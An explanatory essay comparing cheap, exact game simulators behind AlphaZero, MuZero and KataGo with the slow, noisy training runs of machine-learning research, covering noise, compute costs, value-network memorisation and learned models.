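# Cheap exact game simulators versus costly noisy machine-learning experiments

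## How games and machine-learning research produce feedback

Game-playing programs and machine-learning (ML) researchers both improve by trying things and looking at the results, but the researchers' results take longer to get and are noisier. A chess program can play a whole game against itself in seconds, and the rules of chess determine who won. To find out whether a change improves a language model, a researcher has to train the model with that change. This can take hours or days on expensive processors, and the score varies slightly between repeated runs.

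DeepMind's program AlphaZero is the standard example of learning from results that each take little compute to produce. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go but no human games to study. Within 24 hours of training, it was beating a world-champion program in each. How much of that success depended on a plentiful supply of exact results, and can anything make up for the lack of such a supply in machine-learning research?

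### Feedback in a game

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains that most strong game programs since the 1950s have combined a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which assigns a number to a position. Looking ahead requires a simulator, a program that returns the exact next state and final result of any sequence of actions with very little computation. A chess simulator is a small program that holds the rules, updates the board after each move and recognises checkmate.

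Suppose White can capture an undefended rook with the queen, but the queen is also the only piece guarding against checkmate on White's back rank. AlphaZero's neural network serves as both a policy network and a value network. For a given position, it assigns each move a probability, which is a guess at which moves deserve attention, and estimates the final result between -1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A half-trained network may well favour the capture and rate the resulting position at +0.8, since White is now a rook ahead. Tree search corrects this mistake by trying the capture and Black's replies in the simulator until it reaches checkmate, which the simulator scores as -1 without estimating. The search carries that score back up the line of moves, which lowers the capture's average score, and later passes explore other moves.

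AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which makes many such passes and has to decide each time which move to follow. Plaat gives the classic rule. At each position the search gives every available move a score and follows the move that scores highest:

$$\text{score} = \frac{W}{m} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $W$ is the number of those tries that ended in a win, and $M$ is the number of visits to the position where the move is made. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them. AlphaZero's version also uses the policy network's probabilities.

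The training data come from self-play, in which the program plays both sides. When a game ends, the rules supply its result $z$, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The search improves on the network's initial predictions, and training then brings the network's predictions closer to the search's output.

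### Feedback from an ML experiment

An ML experiment is a training or evaluation run that measures how a proposed change affects a model's score. One common change is to swap the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights based on its errors. AdamW is the standard optimizer, and Muon is a newer alternative. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with each optimizer, using the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. They compared validation loss, the prediction error on text held back from training. Averaged over the run, Muon's loss was 3.25% lower than AdamW's on one model and 4.46% lower on the other.

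They did this five times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights, and changing it changes the score even when everything else stays the same. The resulting spread is called seed noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures it by training several models with identical settings, averaging each one's scores over its last few checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and taking the standard deviation across the models. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), a study of another type of language model, three ways of using Muon lowered validation loss by between 0.031 and 0.116, while the seed-to-seed spread for AdamW was about 0.010. Those gains are clearly larger than the noise, but a gain of 0.005 on a single run would be too small to distinguish from it. Single runs are common. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, uses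 one seed per configuration because repeats cost too much.

Akhtar and colleagues also had to choose settings such as the learning rate for each optimizer. They tried 23 candidates per optimizer on each task. They trained the language-model candidates for only 1,000 steps with one seed, then trained the winners for the full 5,000 steps. The short runs are proxy runs, which are smaller or shorter training runs used to predict which choice will be better at full scale. The method assumes that the ranking at 1,000 steps holds at 5,000. It also assumes that the same candidates would have won with another seed, which they did not check.

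### Mapping one onto the other

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, write ML research down in nearly the same form as a game. The state at step $t$ is $s_t = (e, h_t)$, where $e$ is the task (a model, a training budget and a reference recipe) and $h_t$ is the record of experiments so far. The action $a_t$ is a proposal for the next experiment. Someone implements it and trains the model, and the run gives a validation loss $\ell_t$. The gain is

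$$g(s_t, a_t) = b_e - \ell_t$$

where $b_e$ is the loss of the reference recipe, so a positive gain means an improvement. The proposal and its measured result then join the record, which gives the next state.

| In a game | In ML research |
|---|---|
| Position | Task and record of past experiments |
| Move | Next experiment |
| Final result | Measured gain over the reference |
| Simulator | The training run itself |
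| Policy network | Whoever or whatever proposes experiments |
| Value network | A predictor of experimental results |
| Self-play | No close counterpart |

Some automated research systems already search in this way. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on AIDE, in which a language model explores a tree of programs. The model adds each node by drafting a program, debugging one that crashed or making a single change to one that works, and each new node requires one real execution. One of the selection rules that *MLE-World* adds gives a bonus to candidates with uncertain outcomes, which is the same idea as the second term of the tree-search formula.

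### Where the mapping is loose

A chess move usually earns no reward by itself. Its value depends on the moves that follow, and the result comes at the end of the game. A machine-learning experiment returns its own score, so Lin and colleagues train their system to maximise the expected gain from the next proposal rather than the total gain over a series of experiments. This is closer to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts in few tries. Plaat describes Monte Carlo tree search as this problem applied recursively, with each position as a bandit problem and each move as one of the slot machines. Choosing an experiment may require little more than the top level of that search. If so, the lack of a simulator for looking many steps ahead matters less in research than the comparison with chess suggests.

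In Plaat's example, a gambler chooses between two slot-machine arms. One pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1, and the other pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second is worth twice as much per try, yet after 50 tries the gambler has about a 90% chance of having won nothing from it. A research group that can afford only fifty experiments faces much the same problem with rare, large improvements. The example counts only the immediate payoff of each try, however. In AIDE, a good program also becomes the starting point for later ones, and a run with no gain can still be worth its cost if the result changes what the researcher tries next.

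Research also has no fixed list of moves. AlphaZero's network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible chess moves and sets the illegal ones to zero. If it gives a good move too low a probability, the search can still try that move because it is on the list. Lin and colleagues' system proposes experiments in free text, which a second model turns into code. Some proposals are impossible to implement and others repeat earlier ones, so the training has to penalise both. A more serious problem is that the search cannot find an idea the system never proposes.

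Winning is the goal in chess, whereas validation loss is a proxy for another goal, and the choice of measure can change which method wins. Muon needs more computation per step than AdamW. When Akhtar and colleagues gave the two optimizers equal training time instead of equal data, AdamW did better on both language models, by 6.96% and 3.38%. They warn that this may not hold for larger models or faster implementations.

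Later training can also reverse the ranking. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it on a narrower task. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, on models of 30 million to 600 million parameters. They tuned both for the lowest pretraining loss, and Muon's was consistently lower. After fine-tuning, they measured how well each model had learned the new task and how much it had forgotten of the old text. With enough pretraining data, AdamW gave the better combination of the two, so a researcher who chose by pretraining loss would have picked the wrong optimizer. For fine-tuning on mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens (word pieces) of pretraining text per parameter in the smallest model and at only 10 in the largest.

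Other evidence points the other way. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), models of 1.2 billion parameters pretrained with Muon scored higher on all four benchmarks after fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW, even when pretrained on eight times the data that the Chinchilla rule prescribes for their size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best Muon-pretrained version reached 33.8% and the best AdamW-pretrained version 27.8%. The two studies use different measures, one tracking losses on new and old text and the other benchmark scores, so even the choice between two optimizers can depend on what the researcher measures.

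Some researchers narrow the problem until it looks more like a game. Fortune (2026) describes a loop called autoresearch, set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The AI agent may change only one file, it has one metric to improve, and every experiment has a fixed time limit. These rules define the score and limit the possible moves, but they don't guarantee that the metric is the right one.

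### Four differences

An outcome is one finished game with its result, or one finished experiment with its measured score. Even in a setup as tidy as Karpathy's, research outcomes differ from chess outcomes in their cost, noise, delay and the number anyone can collect.

AlphaZero took about 40 milliseconds per chess move during training, while Lin and colleagues estimate that one training run of a fairly small language model takes roughly 45 hours on a current high-end processor.

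A game result is not perfect evidence either, because a player can make a good move and lose through a later blunder. But the rules add no error to the result, and a program can average the effects of later play over a great many games. In ML, the measurement itself is noisy, and averaging requires repeating expensive training runs. If single runs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two averages of $n$ independent runs each has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.010$, a gain of 0.005 reaches two standard errors only at 32 runs per side, or 64 training runs in total.

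Errors also accumulate when a program makes the decisions. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a system in which teams of AI agents share the best program found so far. A change that scored better only by luck would become the baseline for every later comparison. The system therefore accepts a gain immediately only if it exceeds two standard deviations of the noise, and reruns smaller gains with a second seed.

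Delay is separate from cost. Twenty machines can run twenty experiments at once for the same total cost as one machine running them in sequence, but an experiment whose design depends on an earlier result has to wait for it. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) points out that a single action in ML engineering, training a model, can take days. The paper adds that delay harms learning directly, because by the time a result arrives, the system in training may have changed so much that the result concerns choices it would no longer make, and the usual statistical corrections for this become unstable.

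The number of outcomes follows largely from the other three. AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games. Lin and colleagues collected 300 experimental records in advance and gave their system 100 of them to start from. A large laboratory will have more records, but 44 million is more than 100,000 times 300.

These differences affect how much AI systems could speed up AI research. If researchers can judge an idea only by running it, adding automated researchers lengthens the queue for the same processors, and the supply of computing power limits the pace of research. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions a second against 70 million for Stockfish, the program it defeated, because its network's judgement replaced most of the searching. If learned judgement could likewise replace most experiments, limited computing power would slow automated research much less. Yang argues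 that the cost of interaction, and no longer the learning algorithm, keeps AI agents from matching in other areas their success in games. However, AlphaZero learned its judgement from those 44 million exactly scored games, and ML research has no comparable stock of results to learn from.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the need for expensive experiments. One is a learned model, a network trained to predict the consequences of actions, which replaces the simulator. The best-known example is MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, and Yang wants to place such models between AI agents and expensive real trials. Proxy runs replace a large experiment with a small one. Outcome predictors forecast an experiment's result. Ko and colleagues trained a language model on logs of past runs to predict a program's error messages and validation score from its code. Lin and colleagues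 put real experimental records in the prompt of an existing language model and call it a research world model.

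## What exact rules gave AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero contain enough detail to estimate what the rules of the game contributed. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which learned partly from records of human games and beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi.

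### Two jobs for the rules

AlphaGo and AlphaZero use the rules in two places. Inside the search, the rules determine the next position after each move and the result of any line of play that reaches the end of the game. Outside the search, they score each finished self-play game, and the score becomes a training target. The same short piece of code can do both jobs, but a substitute for the rules might do only one. MuZero, for example, uses a learned model inside its search but still learns from real results.

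Silver and colleagues measured part of the value of generating next positions by having the fully trained AlphaGo Zero play without search, choosing the move its network rated most probable. Its Elo rating was 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The search cannot run without next positions, so the 2,130-point difference depends on the rules or a substitute for them. The difference probably understates what the search contributed, because the network had learned its moves by imitating the search during training.

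The original AlphaGo relied on the rules more heavily. When its search reached a new position, it combined the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. In a rollout, a simple program quickly played both sides to the end of the game, and the rules gave the exact result. In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues report that the single-machine program played best with both evaluations (a rating of 2,890), and better with rollouts alone (2,416) than with the value network alone (2,177).

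AlphaGo Zero does not use rollouts. Its search scores each new position with the network's estimate and uses an exact result only when a line of play reaches the end of the game. By 2017, a better network design had helped learned estimates take over most of the scoring in the search, but the rules still produced every next position.

AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor rules, which a program can apply to any final position, because human scoring in Go is not well defined if the players stop before settling the borders of their territory. To save computation, it also resigned games that looked lost. The recorded result of such a game depended on the program's own forecast, so the team played 10% of games to the end to check that no more than 5% of resignations threw away a winnable game. AlphaZero stopped chess and shogi games that ran too long and recorded them as draws. The training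 targets were still very nearly exact, and the method evidently tolerated the remaining errors.

### The training loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random play. For each position $s_t$ in a game, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation is one pass down the tree of possible moves, not a whole game. When a pass reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the search includes that value in the running average of every move on the path.

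After 800 simulations, the program calculates what share of the tries went to each move. These shares are the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}_t$, from which it draws its actual move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root of the search tree, because otherwise the search might never try a move that the half-trained network rated too low.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, which is 0 for a draw. The program then stores one record for each move, $(s_t, \boldsymbol{\pi}_t, z_t)$, where $z_t$ is the result for the player whose turn it was. Training samples positions at random from these records and adjusts the network to reduce the loss $l$ from the previous section.

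The value term, $(z-v)^2$, trains the network on the results of finished games, which the rules determine. The policy term, $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$, trains it on probabilities from the search, which uses the rules to generate next positions. The last term, $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, uses no game data. A game provides very different amounts of information for the first two terms. A chess game of 90 moves, counting both players, yields 90 different sets of search probabilities but only one result, which the program copies into all 90 records.

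The improved network then plays the next games, and its better play produces better training data. AlphaZero always plays with its latest weights and has no separate step to approve each new version.

### How many games the programs played

| Run | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Training steps × positions per step | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 700,000 × 2,048 | 3 days |
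| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 3.1 million × 2,048 | 40 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 700,000 × 4,096 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 700,000 × 4,096 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 700,000 × 4,096 | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's runs were so short because DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. Each run sampled about 2.9 billion positions for training. In chess, those positions came with at most 44 million separate game results, so training used each result about 65 times on average.

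Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps, about four hours into the run. If it generated games at a steady rate, it had played about 19 million of its 44 million games by then. The team did not test whether a run with fewer games could also overtake Stockfish. Buchner (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, mistakenly describes all 44 million games as necessary to beat Stockfish.

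### What a game costs

A computer can apply the rules of Go so quickly that people often describe self-play games as needing almost no computation. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo ran about 1,000 rollouts per second on one processor thread, starting from an empty board. A complete game therefore took about a millisecond, including choosing every move and scoring the result. AlphaGo's policy network took about 3 milliseconds to evaluate a single position, as long as the thread needed to play three games.

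But the simple program that chose the moves in those rollouts was weak. It picked the same move as human experts 24.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the policy network, and its rollouts predicted the winner less accurately than the value network at every stage of play. Useful training games need better moves, which require network evaluations. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, nearly all with an evaluation, so a 90-move game took about 70,000 network evaluations.

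If all 5,000 self-play chips ran for the full nine hours, each chess game took about 3.7 seconds of one chip's time. The same calculation for Go gives 29 seconds per game. That is thousands of times longer than a rollout takes, and almost all of the time went to choosing good moves, with very little spent on the exact simulator. Similarly, being able to score research results with little computation would not by itself make those results worth learning from.

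Once trained, the network also saves computation. Silver and colleagues compared one evaluation by AlphaGo's value network with the average result of 100 games played out by their strongest policy network. The single evaluation was nearly as accurate and used 15,000 times less computation. Training had in effect condensed the results of many finished games into a form that the search could use immediately. An outcome predictor for ML experiments would have to do the same with far fewer finished experiments.

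### Why an exact result is a noisy signal

The rules determine the winner of a game without error. The value network, however, has to learn something else, namely how likely each side was to win from a position much earlier in that game. The 2016 paper defines the value of a position $s$ as an average over all the ways the game might continue:

$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}[z_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_{t \ldots T} \sim p]$$

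Here $p$ is the policy that chooses the remaining moves $a_t$ to $a_T$. The result of one finished game is an unbiased estimate of this average, meaning that it is right on average, but any single result can be far off.

Suppose the player to move wins from some position 60% of the time and loses the other 40%. The position's true value is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, but each game ends in either +1 or -1. Without draws, the variance of one result is $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance of winning. Here the variance is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.98, so the program would have to finish the game from that position 384 times to estimate its value with a standard error of 0.05.

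Most positions beyond the opening occur only once, so the network has to average over similar positions. That works only if similar positions appear in many different games.

By this measure, a program learns less from a game than a researcher learns from a training run. If one move gives a 50% chance of winning and another gives 52%, the standard deviation of a single win-or-loss result is 50 percentage points, 25 times the size of the effect. The difference reaches two standard errors only after 5,000 games with each move, whereas 32 runs per side were enough in the optimizer example of the previous section. But 10,000 chess games take about 10 chip-hours at AlphaZero's rate, while 64 training runs at 45 hours each take nearly 2,900. The comparison is rough because the chips differ and the 45 hours come from a different study, but it suggests that the advantage of games comes from needing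 little compute and being played in large numbers, and that low noise contributes little.

The same noise affects comparisons between whole programs. AlphaGo Zero produced a new version of its network every 1,000 training steps, and the new version replaced the current best in self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Silver and colleagues set this margin to avoid "selecting on noise alone". For two equally strong players, the standard error of a win rate over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so 55% is two standard errors above an even score. A research group would need extra training runs to check each new baseline as carefully.

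Results also go out of date, because a game shows how a position turned out for the players who finished it, and those players improve during training. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained only on its most recent 500,000 games and had to keep playing new ones.

### When the value network memorised its games

The AlphaGo team found early on that 160,000 games gave too few results to train a value network, even though they contained 29.4 million positions. The games were between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server and averaged about 184 positions each. The team first trained the network on these positions, using the final result of each game as the target for every position in it.

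The network's mean squared error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set. Silver and colleagues explain that successive positions differ by only one stone but have the same target, the game's outcome. The network could lower its training error by identifying which game a position came from and memorising who won, without learning much about what makes a position good.

To fix this, the AlphaGo team generated about 30 million new games and kept one position from each. To vary the positions, they drew a random number $U$ between 1 and 450 for each game. A network that imitated human players chose the first $U - 1$ moves, the next move was a random legal one, and a stronger network played the rest. The stronger network had learned from about 1.3 million other games of self-play. The team saved the position just after the random move, together with the game's result.

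This time the error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set. Training ran for 50 million steps of 32 positions each, so each position came up more than 50 times on average. The network could easily have memorised its examples with that much repetition, but the gap between the two errors remained small.

| Training data | Positions | Separate games | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
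| Human games, value network alone (2016) | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play, one position per game (2016) | 30 million | 30 million | 0.226 | 0.234 |
| Human games, joint network (2017) | 29.4 million | 160,000 | 0.177 | 0.185 |

This is the most direct evidence in these papers on how many independent outcomes a value network needs. The number of positions hardly changed while the number of separate results rose almost 190-fold, and the memorising stopped. However, the self-play games came from different players, and each network was tested on its own kind of game, so the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 may partly reflect games that were easier to predict. The team also did not try a million or five million games, so we don't know how many they needed.

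The third row of the table weakens the case for tens of millions. A year later, Silver and colleagues trained a new network on the human games, and its test error was only about 5% above its training error, whereas in the first attempt it had been almost double. They attribute the improvement to training the network to predict the players' moves as well as the winner, and to giving the error on the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight. Each position has its own move to predict, so the network had millions of separate examples from which to learn how to represent the board, and 160,000 results were then enough for it to learn to predict the winner without memorising. The network's design had also changed, and the paper does not separate the effects. The ratios are safer to compare than the errors, since the 2017 paper rescales its errors and the 2016 paper does not give its scale.

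Human games were worse training data than self-play, even when the network avoided memorising them. On a separate set of professional games, the network trained on human play predicted winners with an error of 0.207, compared with 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero's network of the same size. AlphaGo Zero also began beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting from random moves.

An outcome predictor trained on experiment logs could have the same problem. A training run that saves 100 checkpoints yields 100 rows of data, but if the target in each row is the run's final score, there is only one result to learn from. The later remedy is encouraging because logs contain many other things to predict. Still, 160,000 games is more than 500 times the 300 records that Lin and colleagues collected for their research system.

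### How far the requirement has fallen

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program that follows AlphaZero's method and starts from random play, but was designed to reach the same strength with much less computation. It trained for 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs, a total of about 1.4 GPU-years. By then it was stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had used about 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip, roughly 50 times as much.

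*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the improvement at several orders of magnitude, but the two GPU totals do not support so large a figure. Comparisons with AlphaZero are less precise, because the chips differ and the published figures for its training compute differ too. Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at about 41 TPU-years, while the AlphaZero preprint reports 34 hours on 5,000 chips, or about 19 TPU-years.

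Much of KataGo's saving in compute comes from treating finished games as scarce. Wu points out that value training gets "only one noisy binary result per entire game", so it benefits from many quick games even if the moves are slightly worse. Policy training benefits from long searches, because a short search rarely disagrees with the network, and the network learns nothing from a search that agrees with it. By Wu's account, AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move are close to the best number for policy training but probably far more than value training needs.

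KataGo instead varies its search effort at random from move to move. At the start of the main run, it searched a quarter of its moves with a limit of 600 positions and the rest with a limit of 100, and it kept only the positions searched with the higher limit as training examples. The limit averaged 225 positions, so the same computation could produce about 2.7 times as many games as using the 600 limit for every move. After two days, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.

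A second change draws more information from each result. At the end of a game of Go, the rules determine who owns each of the 361 points on the board and the winning margin. KataGo learns to predict both, as well as the winner. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the ownership of the points shows that the mistake was there, which the result alone does not. Wu found that these extra targets still helped at the end of his comparison runs, when the programs played at about the level of human professionals.

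Wu suggests that, more generally, training improves when a network also predicts the components of the result it is trained to predict. ML experiments have components too, such as the benchmark scores that make up an average, but unlike the ownership of a point in Go, each of those scores has its own seed noise.

KataGo reduced the computation far more than the number of games. Its main run used 4.2 million games, some of them on smaller boards, which is a fifth of AlphaZero's 21 million in Go but close to the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. These programs reached different strengths, so the counts are only a rough guide. They suggest that better methods reduced the computation per game and made each game more informative, but that training still took millions of games.

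The savings may not carry over fully to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of training under limited computing power, treats KataGo as its closest practical precedent. It notes that training may benefit more from finishing more games in Go and from searching more positions in chess, so the best way to divide computing power in one game may not suit the other.

Millions of exactly scored games did not make KataGo's judgement reliable in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a successful attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using opponents built specifically to defeat it. In principle, researchers could build the same attack on top of any AlphaZero-style training system, though the paper's result is for KataGo. Self-play gives exact results only for the kinds of positions the program itself reaches,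 and an opponent with a different style can lead it into others.

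## What MuZero removed and what it still needed

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced two years after AlphaZero, looks ahead without a simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and beat the previous best average scores on 57 Atari games. Because it doesn't need a simulator to look ahead, MuZero is the obvious precedent for ML research, where nobody can write down rules that turn a change in a training recipe into a score. But it still had to play the real games, and it played a great many of them.

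### Three functions in place of the rules

Inside its search, MuZero uses a neural network for everything that AlphaZero took from the rules, including the list of legal moves. The network has three parts:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ converts the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a hidden state $s^0$, an array of numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action $a^k$ and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward $r^k$. Like AlphaZero's network, the prediction function $f$ estimates move probabilities $\mathbf{p}^k$ and a value $v^k$, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board position.

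In the earlier position, White's queen can capture a rook but is guarding against checkmate. AlphaZero finds the checkmate in its simulator. MuZero applies $h$ once to the real position, then $g$ for the capture and $g$ again for Black's reply. Its search has no rules for detecting checkmate, so it must rely on $f$ to rate the last hidden state as lost, and $f$ will do so only if MuZero has played enough real games in which similar positions led to a loss.

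The search can continue past the end of a game because nothing in the tree marks a final position. During training, MuZero treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result. Illegal moves can also appear in the tree, but the network soon gives them almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on. The real rules still supply the legal moves for the actual board position.

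### What the model learns to predict

Training takes a stretch of real play and runs the model alongside it. Starting from one position in a stored game, $h$ produces a hidden state, and $g$ advances it through the next five actions that the program really took. At the start and after each step, training compares the model's predictions with what happened in the game:

$$\text{loss} = c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(E^{\text{reward}}_k + E^{\text{value}}_k + E^{\text{policy}}_k\right)$$

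Each $E_k$ measures the gap between a target and the model's prediction after $k$ steps, and the first term is AlphaZero's penalty on large weights. The reward target $u$ is the number of points the program received at that step. The policy target $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the set of search probabilities for that move, as in AlphaZero. In board games, the value target $z$ is the final result, and the reward term drops out because there are no points along the way. Atari games can last for half an hour, so there the target combines the next ten real rewards with the search's own estimate $\nu$ of what follows:

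$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10}\nu_{t+10}$$

The discount $\gamma$, which is 0.997, makes later points count slightly less.

Nothing in this loss requires the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. If the background of a video game changes colour without affecting the score, the model can ignore it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, work out when a model can leave things out and still be good enough for planning. The value of a policy $\pi$, written $v_\pi$, is the total reward that a program can expect from following it. A model is properly value-equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ if it gives each of them the same value as the real environment does:

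$$\tilde{v}_\pi = v_\pi \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

Grimm and colleagues prove that if $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), the best policy in such a model is also the best in reality, however much else the model leaves out. They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on a measure of this kind of error.

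This is encouraging for ML research, because a model of experiments would only have to get the scores right, not reproduce a training run weight by weight. But the set $\Pi$ has to be very large, because planning can miss the only optimal policy if the model misjudges it. A model of experiments would likewise have to be right about recipes nobody has tried.

### The real games still supplied the results

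MuZero's learned model replaced the rules only inside the search. After each search, MuZero played the chosen move in the real game, which returned the next position and eventually the result.

For each board game, MuZero trained on about 2 billion positions (1 million batches of 2,048), compared with about 2.9 billion for AlphaZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 TPUs to play games and only 16 to train the network. The training data always came from the latest 1 million games.

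MuZero did not use a simulator in its search, but it still learned from one, training on 20 billion frames of play per Atari game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) equates 200 million frames with about 925 hours of play at normal speed, so 20 billion would take about ten and a half years without a break. DeepMind's training run took 12 hours, which was possible only because an Atari game is a small program that can run in many copies at once and much faster than a person can play.

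A variant called MuZero Reanalyze used a hundredth of the frames that the original did. It searches positions from old games again with the latest network, which gives better move probabilities to learn from. These searches supplied the policy targets for 80% of training updates. The variant also drew an average of 2 training samples from each stored state, compared with 0.1 for the original. With 200 million frames per game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, while the original's was 2,041%. The best earlier program with a similar amount of data reached 431%.

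Reanalysis reduces the need for real play by letting the program learn more from games it has already finished. It cannot show what would have happened after an action the program never took, except through the learned model's predictions.

### How well the model replaced the rules inside the search

In Go, MuZero's learned model was as useful as the real rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how long the fully trained AlphaZero and MuZero could search per move. Both had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than its training searches. Errors in the learned model did not build up enough over these longer searches to weaken its play.

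The same experiment in Atari gave a weaker result. Scores rose slightly as the number of simulations per move increased, levelled off at around 100 and then declined a little. The paper tentatively attributes this to a less accurate model, but it also reports that MuZero played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network alone. By the end of training, the network may have learned most of what the search could add, in which case even a perfect model would have helped little.

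Search made a larger difference during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the team replaced MuZero's method with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience without a model or search, and kept the network size and amount of training the same. The Q-learning version improved more slowly and finished with a much lower score. In another test, MuZero learned to play well with only 6 simulations per move, fewer than the 8 available actions, and learned to play considerably better with more. These tests cover a single game, but they suggest that the learned model helped mainly by providing better targets to learn from.

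### Two hours of play

Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero on top of MuZero Reanalyze to learn Atari games from far less experience. They tested it on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. They ran their own version of plain MuZero under the same limit, and its median score was 23% of human performance.

One of EfficientZero's three changes to MuZero gives the dynamics function $g$ more to learn from. After each real action, the program receives the real next screen, which $h$ turns into a hidden state. EfficientZero trains $g$ to predict this hidden state, which provides hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step, where MuZero often has only a reward of zero.

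Another change makes the reward easier to predict. In Pong, it is easy to see that a motionless player will miss the ball but hard to tell on exactly which frame the point will be scored. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each step.

EfficientZero's remaining change deals with old data. A game from early in training records the rewards a weaker player collected, which poorly predict what the current player would get. EfficientZero uses fewer of the real rewards the older the data is, and estimates the rest with a new search in the learned model.

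All three changes helped. The median score was 109% of human performance with all of them, 84% without the correction for old data, 55% without the combined reward prediction and 34% without the matching of hidden states. Extra prediction targets had similarly helped KataGo.

| Program | Frames per game | Play at normal speed | Median score (human = 100%) | Games tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | about 10.5 years | 2,041% | 57 |
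| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | about 925 hours | 731% | 57 |
| MuZero, version by Ye and colleagues | 400,000 | about 2 hours | 23% | 26 |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | about 2 hours | 109% | 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 400,000 | about 2 hours | 129% | 26 |

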